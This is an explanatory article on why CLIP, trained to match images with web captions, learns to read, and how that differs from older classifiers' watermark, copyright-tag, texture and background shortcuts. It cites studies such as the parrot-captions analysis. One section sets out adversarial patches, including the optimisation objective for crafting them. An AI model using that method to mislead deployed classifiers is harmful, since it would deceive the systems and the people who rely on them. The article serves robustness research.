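# How learning to read from web captions changes the errors of image-recognition models

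## Two ways to train a vision network

The Decoder reported that CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 image-recognition model, classifies a photograph of an apple as an iPod when the apple has a handwritten "iPod" note on it. OpenAI calls this a typographic attack and believes that earlier vision systems were not vulnerable to it.

CLIP and the systems before it are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, start out more or less random. Training runs examples through the network, computes a number that measures how wrong the output is (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the network has learned whatever skills lower the loss on those examples. CLIP differs from a 2010s classifier mainly in its loss and its training examples.

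### Choosing from a fixed list

In the 2010s, the standard way to build an image classifier was to train a network on a large set of photographs that people had sorted into a list of categories. The best-known such set is ImageNet, whose usual version has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. A single-task classifier learns only to assign each image one label from such a list.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, describe the usual arrangement. The network turns the pixels into a vector $h$, which is simply a list of numbers. Its last layer holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each of the $D$ classes, and a function called softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

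$$p_c = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot h + b_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{D} \exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}$$

The loss for one image is the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. The loss is about 0.01 when this probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

The symbol $y$ is only a position in the list. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which introduced CLIP, that most image datasets store a numeric id with each picture and keep the English names in a separate file. Two datasets they looked at, of flowers and German traffic signs, did not seem to include that file. A single-task classifier doesn't need the names. If apples are class 17 and iPods are class 802, swapping their names in the file does not change the loss, and the network never receives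 the letters of either name as part of its label.

The loss also contains no information about how classes relate to each other. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database in which a Labrador retriever is a canine, a canine is a mammal, and so on. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 study of CLIP's internal units led by Gabriel Goh, notes that networks typically treat the classes as unstructured labels anyway. If a network gives the correct breed of dog a probability of 0.3, the loss is the same whether the other 0.7 goes to another breed or to a lorry.

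The list also limits which details training rewards. According to Radford and colleagues, ImageNet's 1,000 classes include just one label for all traffic and street signs, so a network can ignore what a particular sign shows without being penalized in training. They suspect this is why CLIP's features beat those of the best ImageNet model by 14.7 percentage points on German traffic signs, but they did not test that explanation.

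### Matching pictures to captions

CLIP's training data have no list of classes. Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million images from the web, each with its accompanying text. For variety, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. They built the query list starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. The text is usually a full sentence and rarely a single word.

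Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict an image's caption word by word, but it learned slowly. A much simpler model, which predicted only which words occur in the caption, not their order, learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times as fast. Part of the difficulty is that many different texts could reasonably accompany the same picture, so the exact wording is hard to predict. They therefore switched to an easier problem, contrastive image-text training, in which the network only has to match each image with its caption. This made learning another four times as efficient.

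A single training step takes a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs; for CLIP, $N$ is 32,768. One network, the image encoder, turns each image into a vector. A second network, the text encoder, turns each caption into a vector with the same number of entries. Such a vector is an embedding. The next operation scales every embedding to length 1, so that only its direction matters. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$. Their cosine similarity is

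$$s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

All these similarities together form a table with $N$ rows for the images and $N$ columns for the captions. The true pairs lie on the diagonal. The remaining $N^2 - N$ entries, more than a billion of them in CLIP's case, are wrong pairings. Training should raise the numbers on the diagonal and lower the others, and the loss that does this is

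$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}\right]$$

The first term is a softmax along row $i$, which gives the probability of the image's own caption out of all $N$ captions in the batch. The second is a softmax down column $i$, which gives the probability of the caption's own image out of all $N$ images. The loss is the average of the two over the whole batch.

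The symbol $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that sets how sharply the softmax reacts to differences in cosine similarity. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but kept it from falling below 0.01. At 0.07, a caption whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another caption's gets about four times the probability. At 0.01, it gets about 22,000 times the probability, so a small difference in similarity can decide the answer.

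The two losses are closely related. Each row of the table is an ordinary cross-entropy problem, and Radford and colleagues describe each training step as a new, randomly created classification dataset with 32,768 classes and one example per class. The losses differ in where the class vectors come from. In a single-task classifier, $w_c$ is a free set of numbers attached to a position in a list. CLIP replaces it with $v_j$, which the text encoder computes from the words of a caption. Two captions that share words or have similar meanings can therefore get similar vectors, and what the network learns about a word in one caption carries over to every other caption containing that word.

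Radford and colleagues say that they train CLIP's two encoders jointly, meaning that a single loss for a single task adjusts both encoders at the same time, each from scratch. The phrase is easy to misread because joint training in machine learning often means training one network on two tasks, for instance naming objects and transcribing text, with a separate loss for each.

Reading helped CLIP match images to captions, although it had no reading task and nobody supplied transcriptions of the words visible in its training images. For example, a photograph may show a shop's name on its sign, with a caption that mentions the name. An image encoder that can extract the name from the pixels will place the image closer to its own caption than to the captions of other shops, which lowers the loss. Telling dog breeds apart or recognising a city helps in the same way. Radford and colleagues noticed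 early in the project that CLIP had begun to read in a primitive way, and the ability seemed to improve steadily as the work continued.

### Zero-shot classification

The similarity table also gives a classifier, without any further training. For a task with $K$ classes, one writes each class name into a short sentence such as "A photo of a dog." and runs the $K$ sentences through the text encoder, which returns embeddings $t_1, \dots, t_K$. For an image with embedding $u$, the probability of class $c$ is

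$$p_c = \frac{\exp(u \cdot t_c/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(u \cdot t_k/\tau)}$$

CLIP classifies an image by picking the class description that matches it best, just as it learned to match images with captions during training. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples of the classes. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard single-task classifier trained on all 1.28 million labelled training images.

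Because the class name is now text, its wording matters. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", the bird and the construction machine. A single-task classifier can separate them because they have different positions in its list of classes, but a text encoder given only the word "crane" has no way to distinguish them. Radford and colleagues found that putting the name into the sentence "A photo of a …" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 sentence patterns added another 3.5.

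On datasets that test reading, the candidate texts are the words or numbers that might appear in the picture, and Radford and colleagues got better results when they put quotation marks around them. As with objects, the model computes one similarity per candidate and picks the highest. The similarity doesn't show which part of the picture produced it, so if a handwritten note moves the image's embedding closer to "A photo of an iPod" than the fruit moves it to "A photo of an apple", the model answers iPod.

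### The parts of a vision transformer

The first CLIP models used two kinds of image encoder. Five used a ResNet, a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the image. Three, including ViT-L/14, the best of the eight, used a vision transformer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) developed the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* by taking a design from language processing and feeding it pieces of an image in place of words.

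The pieces are square patches. ViT-L/14 cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A learned matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. Without these position vectors, the input would be an unordered set of patches. In a test by Dosovitskiy and colleagues that gave the classifier five labelled images per class, omitting the position vectors lowered ImageNet accuracy from 64.2% to 61.4%.

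The network adds one more vector, the class token, to the patch vectors. This token corresponds to no part of the image and starts from the same learned values for every image. As the vectors pass through the layers, the class token collects information from the patches, and its final state represents the whole image. In CLIP, a linear projection then turns this state into the image embedding.

Attention heads do the collecting. Each head computes three smaller vectors from every token (a token is any of the vectors in the sequence, patch or class): a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight with which token $i$ draws on token $j$ is

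$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a query, and the head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Queries and keys thus determine where a head draws information from, and values determine what it copies. When $i$ is the class token and the weights are large on a few patches, the head is moving the content of those patches into the representation of the image. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers with 16 heads each, 384 heads in all.

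Every layer has two parts, the attention heads and a small two-layer network (the MLP) that processes each token by itself. Neither part replaces the token. Each one computes something and adds it to what is already there. For the class token, this means that the final state $z_{\text{final}}$ is a sum:

$$z_{\text{final}} = z_0 + \sum_{\ell}\left(\sum_{h} a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell\right)$$

Here $z_0$ is the starting value, $a_{\ell,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $\ell$ added, and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP in that layer added. Researchers can compare a single term with the embedding of a text, or delete it and see how the classification changes. But the network rescales the sum before using it, and each head computes its term from what earlier layers have added, so deleting an early term can change many later ones.

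### Linear probes

Another way to examine a network is to test what a very simple classifier can predict from the activations at one of its layers. Alain and Bengio call such a classifier a probe and compare it to a thermometer. The probe computes $\text{softmax}(W h_k + b)$, where $h_k$ is the vector of activations at layer $k$, and learns $W$ and $b$ from labelled examples by minimising cross-entropy. Training the probe does not change the network's weights.

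Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and had each predict the ImageNet class. The probe on the raw input was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell almost steadily through the network, from 94% after the first block of layers to 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, because they get it only from those layers, but a linear formula can use more of it. A probe that fails at an early layer therefore does not show that the information is missing there.

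Radford and colleagues used probes to compare CLIP with other models on 27 datasets. A probe is a linear classifier that gets its weights from labelled images. A zero-shot classifier differs only in getting its weights from text. On average, CLIP's zero-shot classifier did as well as a probe trained on four labelled images per class. Radford and colleagues think this is because a sentence names the concept directly, whereas a photograph contains many things and the learner has to work out which one the label refers to. When trained on all of ImageNet's training images, the probe was more accurate than the zero-shot classifier, at 85.4% against 76.2%, but the gain mostly did not extend to images from other collections.

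A probe can be trained on different labels from the ones used to train the network. Alain and Bengio suggest using probes to test whether information about any chosen factor is present at a given layer. That factor could be the object in a picture or a word written in it. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. Testing whether the network uses it requires changing the activations and checking whether the output also changes.

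## How older classifiers treat writing, and how they fail

A network trained only to name objects gains little from learning spelling. Some ImageNet classes, such as menu, book jacket and street sign, usually have letters on them, so telling print from other fine patterns lowers the network's loss on those classes. Telling one word from another hardly lowers it further, because a menu is labeled a menu whether it lists soup or steak. A particular word helps only when it often appears with a particular class, like a brand name on a product. Even then, the network can learn the printed name as a shape, just as it learns the shape of a wheel, which doesn't help it recognize any other word.

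Such a network should therefore treat writing mostly as a texture and sometimes as evidence for a particular class. Researchers have found examples of both.

### Units that respond to text

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of a convolutional network trained on ImageNet and nearly identical to AlexNet, a well-known design from 2012. The network's fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each of which applies one filter across the whole picture and produces a 13 by 13 map of where the filter responds. The researchers wrote a program that shows these maps live for webcam video, so a person can move an object in front of the camera and see which channels react.

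They also computed pictures that strongly activate a chosen unit. If $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, the method starts from some image $x$ and repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow r\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $r$ is a small correction, such as a slight blur, that stops the image from filling up with noise.

With these two tools, Yosinski and colleagues found detectors for text, flowers, fruit and faces in the fourth and fifth convolutional layers. The text detectors kept responding as people moved things around in front of the camera. ImageNet has no class for text or faces. Their explanation is that both provide partial information that is useful for deciding the class later. Similarly, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes a scene-recognition network, trained without object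 labels, in which one unit responded much more strongly to 1,000 photographs of aeroplanes than to 1,000 photographs of other things.

The evidence on text units is informal, because Yosinski and colleagues report what they saw with their tool but didn't count the units, measure how reliably they respond, or test whether any unit reacts differently to different words. Their finding fits the idea that the network detects writing without reading it. So does a face unit in Inception, another ImageNet network, because the unit doesn't respond to written names. But Yosinski and colleagues' finding doesn't rule out that some spelling information survives elsewhere in their network.

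### A tag on horse photographs

The best-known case of a classifier using writing as a sign of a class comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used this collection to compare a deep network pretrained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that measures small patterns of edges all over the picture, summarises them in one long vector and applies a linear formula to it. The two did about equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of the class above all others, was 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

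To see what each classifier relied on, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards from the classifier's score $f(x)$ and gives every pixel $p$ a share $R_p$ of it, so that

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

The shares form a heatmap when plotted over the picture. The heatmap was strongest on the horse and its rider for the deep network, but on the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. Some photographs had a copyright tag in that corner, including about a fifth of the horse pictures. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the collection came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright mark, and that neither the organisers nor the participants of the PASCAL challenge noticed the problem for many years.

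Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited pictures to check the heatmaps. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from car to horse. These edits to single pictures show that the tag can decide the prediction, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. A second analysis sorted the heatmaps of all the horse pictures into four groups. Two groups highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. Of the other two, one highlighted horses with riders, and the other highlighted hurdles and other equipment from riding events.

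Lapuschkin and colleagues think the deep network ignored the tag partly because it had earlier been trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied dataset with classes such as zebra and sorrel (a reddish-brown horse). The Fisher vector classifier's design probably mattered too. It divides the picture into areas and gives each its own entries in the vector, which makes it easy to put a large weight on a pattern in one corner.

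The deep network used a different shortcut. Its input had to be square, so the researchers had filled the space at the edges by repeating the border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. Other neural networks can use the horse tag too. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) examined a type of network that has a range of plausible weights instead of a single set, which allows many heatmaps for the same picture. On an example from PASCAL VOC 2007, the tag contributed strongly to "horse" in 95% of the heatmaps.

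### A watermark on cartons

ImageNet has a similar flaw. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found that many training photographs of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, has this watermark. ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of validation images overall.

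In a direct test, Li and colleagues added a half-transparent watermark to every validation image. The watermark was almost as wide as the picture and repeated the two-character Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The average probability it assigned to "carton" across all images rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%.

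That increase is large but much smaller than the 26.7-point drop in accuracy, so mistaking things for cartons probably explains only part of the drop. A watermark of this size also covers some of the object, which could cause other mistakes.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with other watermarks. The changes are in percentage points:

| Watermark | Overall accuracy | Carton accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
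| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 | +40 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.3 | +34 |
| Chinese, "one two three four five six" | −6.1 | +22 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.7 | +18 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
| The letters a to l | −5.5 | +4 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.8 | +4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters, not its content. The table supports the point about content, since the word "shortcut" has very different effects in different scripts. But presence alone isn't enough, since they also note that the effect is strongest when the watermark looks like those in the training pictures, with complex Chinese characters. The validation set has 50 pictures per class, so the 4-point gain for the Arabic watermark is only two more carton pictures classified correctly. ResNet-50 seems to have learned what a line of dense characters looks like and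 to associate it with cartons.

### Why a watermark error is not a reading error

A misleading watermark and a misleading handwritten note cause wrong answers for different reasons, although both involve adding writing to a picture.

In a single-task classifier, the score for "carton" is $w_{\text{carton}} \cdot h + b_{\text{carton}}$, where $h$ is the network's feature vector for the image. The watermark shifts $h$ in a direction that raises this score, because watermarks and cartons appeared together in the training pictures. The network has learned to associate one visual pattern with one label. To associate another piece of writing with another label, it would need training pictures in which those two also appear together.

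CLIP computes its class vectors from the class descriptions. If its image encoder also places a written word near that word's text embedding, then any word the model can read can bias the prediction towards the class of that name. This includes words that nobody has tested and words in class lists that people write long after training.

Changing the word in the image can tell the two errors apart. A classifier with the carton shortcut should still predict "carton" when the characters change but keep their general look. If a model is reading, changing "iPod" to "pizza" should shift its prediction towards pizza. Translating the word is another useful test, because a pattern detector depends on how the script looks, not on what the word means.

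The difference also affects how the models can be repaired. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 on pictures with random watermarks in Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. The test watermark then lowered accuracy by 5.8 points instead of 25.4. The repair works because someone had found the pattern and could make it useless as a clue. There is no list of bad patterns for a model that reads, because it uses the same ability for all words.

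Writing could change the answers of earlier vision systems, though not through what the words meant, so OpenAI's belief that these systems were not vulnerable to typographic attacks needs qualifying. CLIP can be misled both by the meaning of words and by writing as a visual pattern. When Li and colleagues added their watermark, zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points. They suggest this is because carton pictures in LAION, a public collection of web images used to train open versions of CLIP, often have watermarks too. A wrong answer after someone adds text is therefore not enough to show that a model has read it.

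### Texture and background

Many of the older classifiers' failures have nothing to do with writing. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tests shape against texture using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One example is a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 gave this picture a probability of 63.9% for Indian elephant, 26.4% for indri (a lemur) and 9.6% for black swan, leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat. People shown the same kind of picture relied much more on shape.

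The strength of this preference depends partly on how the pictures are made. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that the repainting also covers the background, so the pictures seem to have far more texture than shape. When the study made the background white and then restored it step by step, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the amount of background. Larger objects also increased the preference, because the textured area grows faster than the outline. The cat with elephant skin still shows that texture can decide the answer, but a single percentage for "texture bias" partly reflects the test pictures as well as the model.

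Backgrounds are another useful clue that can also mislead classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them. It labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", whereas the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat in the deep network. *Noise or Signal* (2020) confirmed that ImageNet networks can often identify the class from the background alone. The study also measured how much they depend on the background, by pasting cut-out objects onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two is called the background gap. This comparison is sensible because any damage from the cutting and pasting affects both sets of pictures. Li and colleagues measured a gap of 5.2 points for a ResNet-50.

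Background and texture are often useful clues, since boats are usually on water and elephants have wrinkled gray skin. Using these clues lowers the training loss and raises accuracy on test pictures from the same source. It reduces accuracy only under a distribution shift, when an object appears in an unusual place or with an unusual surface.

### Computed patches

An attacker can also look for a pattern that no training picture contains. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) computed a small image that, placed in a scene, makes a classifier report a chosen class. In one demonstration they put a printed sticker aimed at the class "toaster" on a table, and the classifier labeled a photograph of the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a picture from the same work in which the patch changes the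 label from "banana" to "toaster", and notes that the patch does not look like a real object.

Let $A(p,x,t,l)$ be the picture that results from pasting patch $p$ into image $x$ at location $l$, after a transformation $t$ such as a rotation or a change of size. For a target class $\hat y$, the attacker looks for

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log P\big(\hat y \mid A(p,x,t,l)\big)\right]$$

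Because the average covers many images, transformations and locations, the patch works in scenes the attacker has never seen and keeps working when someone moves or turns it. Many other attacks change a single picture too slightly for people to notice. A patch is plainly visible, but the attacker doesn't need access to the rest of the picture.

Such a patch has to be computed. *PatchCleanser* (2021), which proposes a defence against patches, notes that Brown and colleagues had access to the internals of the classifier they attacked. Later attackers found ways to work without this access. For *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a set of ready-made test patches, researchers optimised patches against several networks together so that the patches would also mislead other networks.

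Like the carton watermark, a toaster patch is one pattern for one label, but the attacker computes it instead of relying on a coincidence in the training data. Changing the target from toaster to piano requires computing a new patch, while writing a different word may be enough to change the target for a model that can read.

### Newer classifiers

Larger networks and more training data have reduced some of these failures. Li and colleagues compared models up to 2022, among them vision transformers of the size called ViT-L/16. They trained or obtained one version that had seen only labelled ImageNet pictures. Another, MAE, first learned to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet pictures, and a third, SWAG, first learned from 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. The figures are in percentage points, and those for ResNet-50 differ a little from the earlier ones because the researchers retrained its last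 layer:

| Model | Loss with watermark | Carton gain with watermark | Loss on repainted pictures | Background gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet labels only | 6.1 | 34 | 61.4 | 6.5 |
| ViT-L/16, MAE | 4.4 | 22 | 62.5 | 3.5 |
| ViT-L/16, SWAG | 3.2 | 20 | 63.5 | 2.9 |

The watermark reduced the transformers' overall accuracy far less. But the transformer trained only on ImageNet labels gained as much accuracy on cartons as ResNet-50 did. It still used the watermark as evidence for a carton, though the watermark rarely outweighed a clear view of another object. All four models lost more than 60 points on repainted pictures. Some of that loss may come from the repainting itself, which can make an object hard to recognise whatever cues a model uses.

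Making a classifier rely less on one shortcut can make it rely more on another. Li and colleagues showed this with artificial pictures of city and country cars, in which the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95% of the time. A standard network had an average accuracy of 97.6%, with each combination of car, background and object weighted by its share of the training pictures. Its accuracy was 15.3 points below this average when only the background was unusual, 11.2 points below when only the second object was, and 69.2 points below when both were. One repair method, which balanced the training pictures for the second object, removed the network's dependence on that object, but the drop in accuracy from an unusual background grew to 60.2 points. The same happened on ImageNet, where extra training with repainted pictures reduced the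 reliance on texture but raised the carton gain from 30 to 36 points.

One method trains a separate last layer for each known shortcut and another for ordinary pictures, and a small classifier sets the weight of each layer. With ResNet-50, it reduced the accuracy lost to watermarks to 6.2 points and the background gap to 3.8. It also reduced reliance on texture. The method works only for kinds of shortcut already identified.

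More recent work has not removed this limit. *MiMu* (2025), a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, aims to weaken them rather than eliminate them, and leaves open how they interact. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that real data contain several shortcuts, that any collection of edited pictures covers only some of them, and that the field has lacked a theory of when fixing one makes another worse. It also cites a proof that training data alone cannot determine which features are shortcuts, because two different causal explanations can produce exactly the same data. Recognizing that a copyright tag is not part of a horse therefore requires knowledge from outside the data.

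## How web captions teach an image encoder to read

Reading lowers CLIP's loss when a caption contains words that are also visible in the picture, and many web captions do.

### Two mugs

In this invented example, a shop sells two mugs that are identical except for the printed word, which is "Boston" on one and "Denver" on the other. Their captions are "Boston mug" and "Denver mug", and a training batch consists of just these two image-caption pairs.

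An image encoder that recognises mugs but not letters gives both pictures the same embedding. The captions then can't be matched to the pictures better than by chance, so the best prediction gives each caption a probability of one half, with a loss of $-\ln 0.5 = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Learning more about handles or glaze doesn't lower the loss, because these are the same on both mugs.

Suppose the encoder then learns to pick up some of the print, so that each picture's cosine similarity with its own caption is 0.2 higher than with the other caption. At a temperature of 0.1, the right caption now gets a probability of 0.88, and the loss falls to

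$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{-0.2/0.1}\right) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-2}\right) \approx 0.127$$

A single-task classifier gains nothing from reading here, because the label of both pictures is "mug".

The gradient of the contrastive loss also determines what a printed word does to the embedding. Let $u$ be the embedding of the Boston picture, $v_B$ and $v_D$ the embeddings of the Boston and Denver captions, and $p$ the probability of the right caption. Leaving aside the rescaling to length 1, the part of the loss that picks a caption for this picture pushes $u$ by

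$$\frac{1-p}{\tau}\,(v_B - v_D)$$

The captions differ only in the city name, so the printed word comes to shift the image embedding in the same direction that the typed word shifts the text embedding. The loss has no term that separates the representation of the word from that of the mug.

The factor in front, which is the strength of the push, is 5 while the encoder cannot read and about 1.2 once the loss has fallen to 0.127. The encoder therefore learns little else from a picture that it can match to its caption by reading alone.

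CLIP's batches hold 32,768 image-caption pairs. If one caption in 3,000 described a mug, a batch would contain about eleven of them, and recognising the object would narrow the choice to those eleven. If the mugs looked alike, that would leave a loss of about $\ln 11 \approx 2.4$, which the encoder could reduce only by reading the print on the mug. In a batch of 100 pairs, the mug would usually be the only one, so reading the print would help little.

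How much an encoder learns to read should depend on how often captions repeat words that appear in their pictures. If the captions were "my favourite mug" and "a gift from my sister", reading the city names would not help match them to the pictures.

### How often captions repeat the picture

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text-spotting program over the images in LAION-2B and compared the words it found with the words in each image's caption. LAION-2B is the set of about two billion image-caption pairs used to train OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

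Text appeared in 54.6% of the pictures. Across the whole dataset, 15.4% of caption words also appeared in the picture by exact match, and 30.5% by fuzzy match, which accepts small differences in spelling. Exact matching misses some repeated words because the program that reads the pictures' text sometimes misreads a letter, and because "Denver" followed by a comma counts as a different word from "Denver". Fuzzy matching can count words that are similar only by chance, so the true share probably lies between the two figures.

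A parrot caption repeats at least one word visible in its picture. Counting only exact matches, LAION-2B contains 664 million of them, which is 33% of all captions and 61% of the captions of pictures with text. The study's introduction puts the share at over 90%, but the study's counts don't support that. The shared word may be only "the", so some parrot captions do little to teach an encoder to read. Many others consist almost entirely of words from the picture.

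LAION-2B contains real captions like those of the invented mugs. One is "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug", whose first four words appear on the mug. Another is "Flute is my super power Tote Bag". The caption for a book cover is often just the title and the author. Captions for posters, advertisements, slides and screenshots of television programmes also often repeat words in the picture. The larger a word is in the picture, the more likely the caption is to contain it.

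### How much CLIP relies on the words

To test whether CLIP uses repeated words, Lin and colleagues painted out text in LAION-2B pictures, filling each area from its surroundings. They then measured the cosine similarity between each picture and its caption with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model. As a control, they painted over areas where a different picture had text, which removes some of the picture but usually not its words.

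| Picture | Average similarity to its caption |
|---|---:|
| With text, unchanged | 0.336 |
| Repeated words painted out | 0.299 |
| Control for repeated words | 0.334 |
| All text painted out | 0.297 |
| Control for all text | 0.326 |
| Without text, unchanged | 0.322 |

Painting out only the words that the caption repeats lowered the similarity by 0.037, about twenty times as much as the control did. Painting out the remaining text lowered it by another 0.002. At a temperature of 0.01, the lowest that CLIP's training allowed, a drop of 0.037 divides the odds of the right caption over another caption by about 40.

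Despite these averages, removing the text raised the similarity for some pictures, such as one of a bag with the name "EMILY" on it, because the text was a distraction. The averages may overstate the effect for web pictures in general, because LAION-2B contains only pairs to which CLIP had already given a high similarity.

### Training with and without parrot captions

CLIP could have learned to read in some other way and then applied the skill to these captions. Lin and colleagues therefore trained CLIP models from scratch on different selections of 3 million or 12 million pairs from LAION-2B, keeping the other settings the same. The table gives the models' zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet in percent; guessing would give 0.1%.

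| Training pairs | ResNet-50, 3 million | ResNet-50, 12 million | ViT-B, 12 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random sample | 20.4 | 36.0 | 31.4 |
| No text in the picture | 22.8 | 40.9 | 37.0 |
| Text in every picture | 7.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Text in every picture, no caption word repeats it | 19.3 | 34.9 | 30.2 |
| At least 30% of caption words are in the picture | 3.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| All caption words are in the picture | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

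Pictures with text whose captions do not repeat it (fourth row) trained a model almost as well as a random sample. The larger ResNet-50 scored 34.9% with these pictures and 36.0% with the random sample. The damage seen in the third row comes from captions repeating the text in the picture, and it grows as they repeat more of it. Average accuracy over 38 test datasets follows the same pattern, at 34.8% for the unrepeated text, 35.4% for the random sample and 11.2% when all caption words are in the picture.

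There are two plausible reasons why models trained on parrot captions recognise objects so poorly. Lin and colleagues see reading as a shortcut. Once a model can match images to captions by reading, training puts little pressure on it to learn anything else, as in the mug example. The second reason is that a caption consisting of a book's title rarely names a visible object, and covers and slides look little like ImageNet's photographs. Even a network that could not read would learn few objects from such pairs. The training runs do not distinguish between these two explanations.

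Results from CC12M also support the link between repetition and lower accuracy. Captions in this web dataset repeat the text in the picture less often than those in LAION-2B. A ResNet-50 trained on 3 million CC12M pairs with text in every picture reached 16.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 20.5% for one trained on a random CC12M sample. The same comparison in LAION-2B gave 7.1% and 20.4%.

Lin and colleagues tested reading with artificial pictures of a single word on a blank background, measuring how similar each picture was to its own word. Among the CC12M models, the similarity was 0.121 after training on pictures without text, 0.186 after training on the random sample, and 0.220 after training on pictures that all contained text. Raising the share of repeated words in the captions did not improve the score further, possibly because captions with more repetition tend to be shorter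 and so contain fewer words to learn.

### The trade-off between reading and seeing

A similarity score for isolated words is a narrow test of reading. Lin and colleagues also trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about pictures and write captions for them, on selections of 3 million pairs. They then trained each version further on the tasks in the table. TextVQA asks about writing in photographs, such as the name on a shop sign, while VQAv2 asks general questions about photographs. The last two columns give the percentage of captions for which the model's first choice of picture was correct. The TextCaps captions refer to text in the picture, and the COCO captions describe ordinary photographs.

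| Training pairs | TextVQA | VQAv2 | TextCaps | COCO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No text in the picture | 13.7 | 71.2 | 31.8 | 50.0 |
| Text in every picture, no caption word repeats it | 14.0 | 71.1 | 38.1 | 49.6 |
| Random sample | 15.4 | 71.1 | 56.3 | 48.9 |
| Text in every picture | 19.1 | 68.9 | 70.1 | 42.9 |
| Similarity drops by at least 0.2 without the text | 21.1 | 66.0 | 64.2 | 33.0 |
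| Similarity drops by at least 0.3 without the text | 18.4 | 64.2 | 60.1 | 26.6 |

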